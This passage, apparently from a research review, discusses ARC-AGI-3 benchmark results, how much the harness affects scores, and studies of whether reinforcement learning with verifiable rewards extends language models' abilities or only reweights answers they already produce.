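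|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, so moderate inefficiency lowers it substantially. An agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, roughly Astra's result on the standard harness.

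### How much the harness matters

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two causes in the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

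OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of dropping them. Without retraining, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model had been losing much of what it learned during play, and learning at test time requires keeping it. In The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose, available to all users and clearly reported. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately.

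The effect was just as large for a stronger model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the model must account for much of the difference between Sol and Astra.

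Besides preserving a model's reasoning, a harness can give it lasting memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA (2026) built such a system around Claude Opus 5, and it completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. NVIDIA compares this with a 30% baseline for the model alone, but that figure appears to be Opus 5's official score on the harder semi-private games, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harness's contribution.

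In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as an executable program, test its predictions against what had happened so far, and use the program to plan. They report 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which would raise the average even if the reruns were no better on average than the first attempts.

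Results on the public games are weak evidence of how a system will do on unfamiliar ones, because a designer who has played the public games can build in what they require. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a "harness" that replays human moves and scores 100%. It also hired researchers to develop harnesses on three public games, then tested the harnesses on games those researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

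### What explains the improvement?

The 2026 scores may mean that models became much better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports this reading. It reports that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic world model, writing the mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Blind search would be very unlikely to do that, because every failed trial uses up actions. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

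A less favourable reading is that the models had practised on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the grid puzzles, whether or not companies intended it. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, in a loop that may produce millions of examples. The private puzzles then lie close to the training data even if none has leaked. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a written solution in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering, although the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers.

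The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September. Its private games differ from the public ones, which makes memorised solutions an unlikely explanation, but practice on thousands of invented games could teach a model which experiments to try first. Without knowing what Astra trained on, outsiders can't tell how much of its efficiency comes from such practice. Applying Chollet's definition would require that information, since it measures new skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, but the benchmark records only the experience gained during the game.

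OpenAI's experiment supports a third explanation, that the early scores understated what models could already do. This clearly explains part of the increase, but it can't explain all of it, because scores on the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The evidence seems to favour a real improvement in learning at test time, helped by better memory and perhaps by practice on similar tasks. Such practice would still be useful in a self-improvement loop, provided that someone can generate tasks similar enough to the ones that matter.

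### What the games leave out

ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. An agent has to discover the goal, but a designer has already fixed it, and the game shows when a level is complete, which serves as a reliable verifier. Determinism also makes experiments unusually informative, because repeating an action in the same state always has the same effect. In a training experiment, by contrast, a change may appear to help only by chance.

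Every game is also known to be solvable, because at least two people have finished it within half an hour. An agent therefore never has to decide whether a problem has a solution, or whether to abandon one question for a more promising one. Research on better AI systems involves both decisions, and a wrong one can set the work back by far more than a few extra moves.

The scoring also excludes the cost of reasoning. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they solved. The benchmark also does not test whether a system retains what it learns. Each game is scored separately, so an agent can score 100% even if it forgets everything afterwards, whereas a self-improvement loop needs to carry its discoveries into later rounds.

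The foundation is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require developing new ideas as well as applying known ones. The first scores, obtained before developers can practise on similar tasks, should help to distinguish general adaptation from preparation for a familiar kind of test.

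## Why a learner can only reinforce what it samples

An agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game learns only from the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because it learns about a problem only from the rewards for the answers the model has sampled. If none of those answers is correct, there is no correct answer to reinforce. A self-improvement loop depends on rare answers, so it matters how rare an answer can be before training misses it.

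### The chance of finding a rare answer

Suppose each sampled answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then with p = 0.5% and 8 samples, the chance of at least one success is 3.9%. With p at one in a million and 1,024 samples, it is 0.1%. An even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p samples, which is 139 in the first case and 693,000 in the second.

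The calculation treats p as fixed, but training on some problems can raise p on others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a model's first 8 samples all failed, and the model solved about 65% of them at some point in training. Extra attempts probably explain part of this, since 8 samples will all fail 92% of the time on a problem with p = 1%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the rest. If the training problems increase smoothly in difficulty, progress at one level makes success at the next more likely, but a large gap between levels leads to a long plateau.

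### What GRPO does when every sample fails

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model samples a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. If one of the 64 answers is correct, its advantage is about +7.9 and that of each wrong answer is −0.13, so a rare success has a large effect.

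If all 64 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the question then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all 64 answers are correct, so the model learns under GRPO only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

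### Feedback after each step

The frequency of feedback can matter far more than the number of samples. If a solution requires 20 binary choices in a row, a learner that guesses gets them all right with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With a sparse reward, given only for complete success, it needs about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of finding the solution. With feedback after each choice, it needs at most two trials per choice, or 40 in total. For N choices with k options each, there are kᴺ possible sequences, but feedback after each choice reduces the search to at most kN trials.

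Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens. They assume that some setting of the weights scores every correct next token above every other token by a margin γ. If the base model assigns the correct answer a probability of α, training needs roughly (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks to raise that probability to 1 − ε. If the base model is barely better than uniform guessing, the number of checks can grow exponentially with N. With a reward after each token, the number grows only linearly with N.

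*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that, in some settings, learning from final answers is harder than learning from step-by-step supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the length. Learning from sparse rewards becomes exponentially harder when complete successes are too rare to sample.

### Coverage and cross-entropy

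The probability a base model gives to good answers is its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model π̂ with a distribution π of good answers. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a random prompt and y is an answer drawn from π. This is the share of good answers that are at least N times rarer under the model than under π, so a lower value is better, despite the name. If an answer has probability 10% under π and 0.1% under the model, the ratio is 100, and the answer counts as missing at N = 50 but not at N = 200. They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when the model draws about N answers and an outside reward picks the best.

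Developers usually monitor pretraining with cross-entropy loss, the average of log(1/π̂(y|x)) over the data. Its excess over the lowest possible value is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π̂). An average can hide what happens to rare answers. For example, a model that makes every good answer e⁵ (about 148) times rarer than under π has a KL divergence of 5. So does a model that matches π on 90% of good answers but makes the other 10% rarer by a factor of e⁵⁰. The first model misses all good answers at N = 20 and none at N = 1,000, while the second misses 10% at both.

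A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, since Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e). But the divergence of whole answers generally grows with their length, so this bound can require exponentially many samples for long answers. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did when N was large.

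Their main theorem explains why pretraining can still produce good coverage. Let K(ε) be the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within ε in log-probability. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true data distribution, and that training returns the model under which the n training examples are most probable. Then for N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

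Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) · min_ε [K(ε)/n + ε] + [K(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n,

where c is a constant. Both parts shrink as the data grow, and the first also shrinks as N grows. Unlike the usual bounds on KL divergence, this one has no explicit factor for the length of the answer.

The theorem covers only answers that the training distribution produces. Chen and colleagues assume that this distribution already gives good answers with reasonable probability. This assumption is plausible for school mathematics, but much less so for a discovery nobody has made.

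### Can better exploration replace coverage?

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the cost of drawing answers from the cost of checking them. They define a coverage coefficient

C = max π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x),

where the maximum is over all prompts and answers, and π* is the best model when training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

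Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling from the base model or from adjusted versions of it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough features, such an algorithm must either check a constant fraction of all possible answers or draw at least on the order of

min{C, exp(1/(2β))}

samples. The proof uses a single hidden answer with a high reward. An algorithm can try different weight settings until one makes the hidden answer likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the base model until the answer appears.

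With an exploration bonus, which rewards a model for trying informative answers, the number of checks doesn't have to grow with C and can stay polynomial in the number of features, however poor the coverage is. But nobody knows an efficient way to carry out the training step with such a bonus. Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that no algorithm can be efficient in both checks and computation if it explores only by sampling from models in the class it trains.

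The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets around this by selecting among the base model's samples. It draws many answers and checks one only when its features differ enough from those of earlier answers. The number of samples still grows with C, but the number of checks doesn't. This would be useful in a self-improvement loop where checking a proposal requires a large training run and generating one takes little compute.

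Foster and colleagues also show that coverage can be much better for individual tokens than for whole answers. If a good answer has H tokens and each is twice as likely under π* as under the base model, the token-level coefficient is 2 but C is 2ᴴ, which is about a million for H = 20. They give an algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level coefficient, even though it receives rewards only for complete answers. They make up for the lack of step-by-step feedback by assuming that the best model adjusts each token's probability through a linear function of known features. All their algorithms rely on some linear assumption, and they call extending them to non-linear models perhaps the most important open question.

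### Experiments with sparse and dense rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the starting probability of an output affects reinforcement learning in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce an exact film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned some copies to make the quotation more likely and others to suppress it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation, before and after training with a sparse reward.

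| Model | Suppressed copy | Unmodified model | Boosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0 → 0 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 28.75 → 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 14.04 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 7.96 → 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 42.8 → 100 |

The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, reached only 10%. The boosted copy of the same small model reached 98.7%, so the model's size did not prevent it from learning the quotation. With groups of eight samples, a success rate of 3.52% gives about 25% of groups a correct sample, and a rate of 0.48% gives fewer than 4% of groups one.

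Clay and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with a dense one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate an output from the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. But the boosted copy did worse than it had with the sparse reward, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact quotation.

The mathematics experiment used one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples before training and 10.2% after training with a sparse reward. With a dense reward, in which another language model gave credit for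 five parts of a known solution, it reached 92.2%. Some of its correct solutions combined partial steps differently from the known solution.

Clay and colleagues' results support the claim that dense rewards can make behaviour reliable when it starts at around 0.5% to 4%, but not their stronger conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. The suppressed mathematics model stayed at 0% even with the dense reward, although its partial credit rose steadily to about 0.6. Starting probability also can't be the only factor, because a sparse reward was enough for the quotation at 3.5% but not for the mathematics problem at 3.9%. Because the model was trained and tested on a single problem, the experiment shows what good feedback can do for optimisation but doesn't test whether the skill transfers.

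### Ways to reach rarer answers, and what they require

Drawing more samples needs no outside knowledge beyond a verifier, but the compute required is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that a sample is correct. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls this approach effective but often impractical at scale. It also criticises a method that needs less compute, rewarding randomness in the model's choices, because this doesn't guarantee that useful rare answers appear and often produces incoherent ones.

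Some ways of adding variety to a model's samples help more than others. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) examined problems on which every answer in a group had failed. Steering the model to a different strategy solved substantially more of them than sampling more or sampling more randomly, so many of the failures came from repeating one approach. But the best strategy was chosen using test results, which a model in training wouldn't have. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) makes small random changes to the model's weights instead of its word choices. This gave a training signal to more groups than it took one from, whereas a method that raised sampling randomness did the opposite. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains a separate explorer, which can pursue novelty at the expense of correctness because only its filtered solutions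 reach the main model. Each method assumes that certain differences are worth trying, and the extra variety is wasted if that assumption is wrong.

Partial credit requires knowing what progress looks like. For the AIME problem, a list of milestones came from a complete solution. Nobody has such a list for an unsolved problem. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps solve the problem. A learned judge can estimate progress, but less reliably on unfamiliar approaches.

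Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find which problems the model could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. The teacher supplied solutions to ten problems of each kind, chosen from near the boundary between the two. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these twenty solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems matched to its current ability.

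Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The number of problems unsolved in 256 attempts, summed over the five models, fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Resampling alone would produce some changes in both directions, but it is unlikely to explain such a large net improvement.

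The gains were uneven. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve on one of the two AIME tests. Ordinary RLVR gave Qwen3-8B a higher pass@256 than the curriculum did on two of the three tests. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the choice of training problems. Still, twenty solutions per round is very little data, which suggests that a small amount of well-targeted outside knowledge can make many more problems accessible to reinforcement learning. A self-improvement loop at the frontier of knowledge has no such teacher for its hardest problems. It would have to get the equivalent from people, experiments, or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

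### Predicting the gains from the base model

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements to make before reinforcement learning starts. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of samples. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each necessary step when told which step to do. If both are high, training should mainly make existing solutions more frequent. If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the model has difficulty combining the steps. If the steps are unreliable too, the model probably needs more supervised training first.

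To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The test problems required two to four operations, including both kinds. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct, before and after the same GRPO training.

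| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| Moving the digit only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

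All three models in the first row performed each operation almost perfectly by itself, yet the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, although it had done no better than they had on the test problems, solving none of them in 64 attempts each. According to the training logs, it solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning. A prediction based on held-out problems can therefore miss rewards that a model will find during training.

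The experiment gives much stronger evidence for full-solution support as a predictor than for primitive coverage. The models in the last row scored close to zero when adding three was the whole task, although they added three correctly within some longer solutions. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage hasn't been shown to improve predictions beyond full-solution support, and that results from small models on artificial tasks may not apply to natural problems.

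Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar pattern in ordinary mathematics. They applied reinforcement learning to successive pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, and checkpoints with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining data increased the gains from reinforcement learning on competition problems much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Drawing more samples per problem during reinforcement learning did not change the final result.

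These predictions are least useful for problems that nobody has solved. The measured pass@k will usually be zero on those problems, which doesn't show whether the model would sample a solution rarely or never. Qu suggests a test that could distinguish the two cases. It gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often the model completes the rest, so it requires a known solution.

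## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model samples, it might make the model more reliable without extending what it can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing RLVR-trained models with their base models. The trained models were more accurate with one sample per problem, but given tens or hundreds of samples, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Researchers still disagree about how far this result extends.

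### Base models at large sampling budgets

In their main experiments, Yue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to AIME, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. Trained models known for strong AIME results started as much as 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind with more samples. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

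The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its percentage scores on those problems and on 821 others.

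| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the other problems, the first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Five other algorithms that reached similar pass@1 had a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, so the capability boundary changed little early in training.

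Lucky guesses complicate such comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model benefits more from this kind of luck because its answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one correct derivation for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is almost impossible. Guessing may well inflate the base models' lead when the most samples are drawn, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

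### What it means to lack an ability

A language model has some chance of producing any finite text, including the correct answer to any problem with a finite answer, because the softmax function gives every possible next token a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that training can still raise a correct answer's probability from negligible to noticeable. However, sampling settings can reduce the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so no other token could appear.

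In practice, therefore, only the questions a model can solve with a finite number of samples matter. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. This is the same as the capability boundary, except that the sampling settings and the checker are also held fixed. If each answer to a question is correct with probability s and all n answers fail, we can be 95% confident only that s is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,024 samples.

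Critics of RLVR often describe it as merely reweighting what the base model already does, but reweighting can have very large effects. Suppose training finds the best compromise between a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. It then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), so the new success rate is

s′ = s·e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s·e^(1/β)).

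With β = 0.05, a success rate of one in a million becomes 99.8%. For someone who can draw only a few samples, that is a new ability. But the model has to produce the one-in-a-million answer before training can reinforce it.

The formula also never makes s′ smaller than s. Perfect reweighting of this kind could remove a question from the empirical support only by sampling chance, so the falling pass@256 in the table must have another cause.

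### Evidence for reweighting

Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models question by question. One of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, comes from ProRL, a 2025 project on unusually long reinforcement learning. The comparison used between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388, only the trained model solved 48, and only the starting model solved 175. If training had left success rates unchanged, the last two numbers would be about equal, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed 841, so training could lose many more than it could gain. The trained model failed 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved and solved 5.7% of those it had missed.

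Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, where linked points must have different colours, a ProRL model solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, while the starting model solved 40%.

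Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The failures were under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model could already solve these problems with an average success rate of 23.5%.

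The same study shows that better formatting can be mistaken for better reasoning. In another small Qwen model, short training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers.

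In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens responsible for the improvement. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted its trained version's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from using the trained model alone (19.3%). Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise its score to 13.2%.

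The base model could therefore generate most of each response once another model had chosen certain tokens. This fits the reweighting account, but those choices were not trivial. The combined system's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the other model's 4% share was about 250 tokens per response, each of which can affect everything that follows.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether exaggerating the base model's own preferences was enough. Power sampling, which here sampled answers in proportion to the fourth power of their base-model probability, brought no consistent gain on AIME. The combined system scored only 14.7% when it used the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word. The trained model had evidently learned from the rewards which less likely choices lead to correct answers.

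### Why training loses answers

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose correct answers because the same weights produce its answers to every question. Suppose one strategy solves 90% of a set of problems, another solves the remaining 10%, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. A base model that uses the first strategy 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 74%. Training can raise this to 90% by making the model always use the first strategy, but then it can't solve the other 10% with any number of samples. The base model reaches 90% with two samples and 94% with three, and approaches 100% with more.

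RLVR rewards each answer separately, so a rare strategy earns no extra reward for solving a few problems that other strategies miss. Actual training is messier than this example, but measurements also show answers becoming less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when they are more varied. Entropy fell from 1.30 for the starting model to 0.66 for a ProRL model, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 3.7 different answers to one over about 1.9. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. Some of the loss of variety is desirable, since some of the lost answers were wrong.

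More randomness in a model's wording doesn't necessarily restore the variety of its answers. After training, the ProRL model chose individual tokens slightly more randomly, but its final answers were less varied. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still trailed the base model at large k.

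High accuracy doesn't require losing this much variety. Zhang and colleagues' combined system had a pass@1 nearly as high as the trained model's, and with 256 samples per problem it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. But it has to run both models at every step.

Learning from worked solutions can also preserve or widen coverage. Wu and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and RLVR to the same base model, using the same problem collection. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's pass@256 on Minerva from 63.2% to 66.9%, while RLVR lowered it to about 55% but gave the better pass@1. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. Cai and colleagues' curriculum also depended on outside knowledge, since it used twenty teacher solutions per round.

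A self-improvement loop can avoid some of the loss by keeping its earlier models. Together, ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its starting model solved 2,611 questions, more than either did alone. However, the loop then has to sample from both models.

### Evidence for new abilities

The ProRL project's original paper argued that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning if it continues long enough. Its training method discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy and periodically resets that copy, which helps keep the answers varied. Wu and colleagues' results partly support the argument, since a ProRL model outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts tested on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*. The two papers are compatible because training can add abilities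 on some tasks while reducing the total number of questions the model can solve.

Stronger evidence comes from artificial tasks, because researchers can control what the base model knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) first taught a model to predict the output of individual string functions. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not trained on, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task when the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

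The reinforcement learning itself had to include combined problems. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on single functions, the model became very good at those but did not learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was much less useful for combined tasks. *OMEGA* reported the same weakness in mathematics.

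Other experiments suggest that knowing the parts isn't always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of three to five algebra problems, with each answer feeding into the next. Reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model could practise on two-function chains, where it was more likely to succeed by chance. A model that starts with three parts may never earn a reward. This would also fit Qu's experiment, in which two Qwen models learned nothing until they had seen some combined examples, while a Gemma model began with a few lucky successes.

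Two other studies suggest that the effect extends beyond invented string functions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and with arrangements of operations it had never practised, though some deeply nested arrangements remained difficult.

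*Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on two-part problems made by joining existing ones, then tested them on three-part problems. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems, this raised accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% in a 30-billion-parameter one. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same problems given many attempts.

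### New procedures in a fully known task

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest case of a new procedure in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Their task is to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by applying fixed rules. If ae can become c, and bc can become a, then bae can become bc and then a. They trained a small model from scratch on single-rule steps, so they knew its whole training distribution and could check every step it wrote. During reinforcement learning, an answer earned a reward if it had the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some steps were invalid.

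Solutions were limited to 256 tokens. Of the five difficulty levels, only level 1 has problems whose shortest solution made of single-rule steps fits within this limit. That solution exceeds the limit by one step at level 2, two steps at level 3, and more at each level after that, so the model can solve problems above level 1 only by taking shortcuts. With 1,024 samples per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of problems at level 1, 18.8% at level 2, 6.3% at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, the model reliably solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 samples.

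The trained model had learned to combine steps. It would replace "bae" directly with "a", or apply two independent rules at once, and both kinds of shortcut follow from the rules. Shortcuts that merged successive steps became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at around 12,500. The model increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found, so its success didn't depend on a new lucky guess each time.

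Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers. Fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The likely reason is that GRPO also learns from failures. It favours a feature in proportion to

(share of successful answers that contain it) − (share of failed answers that contain it).

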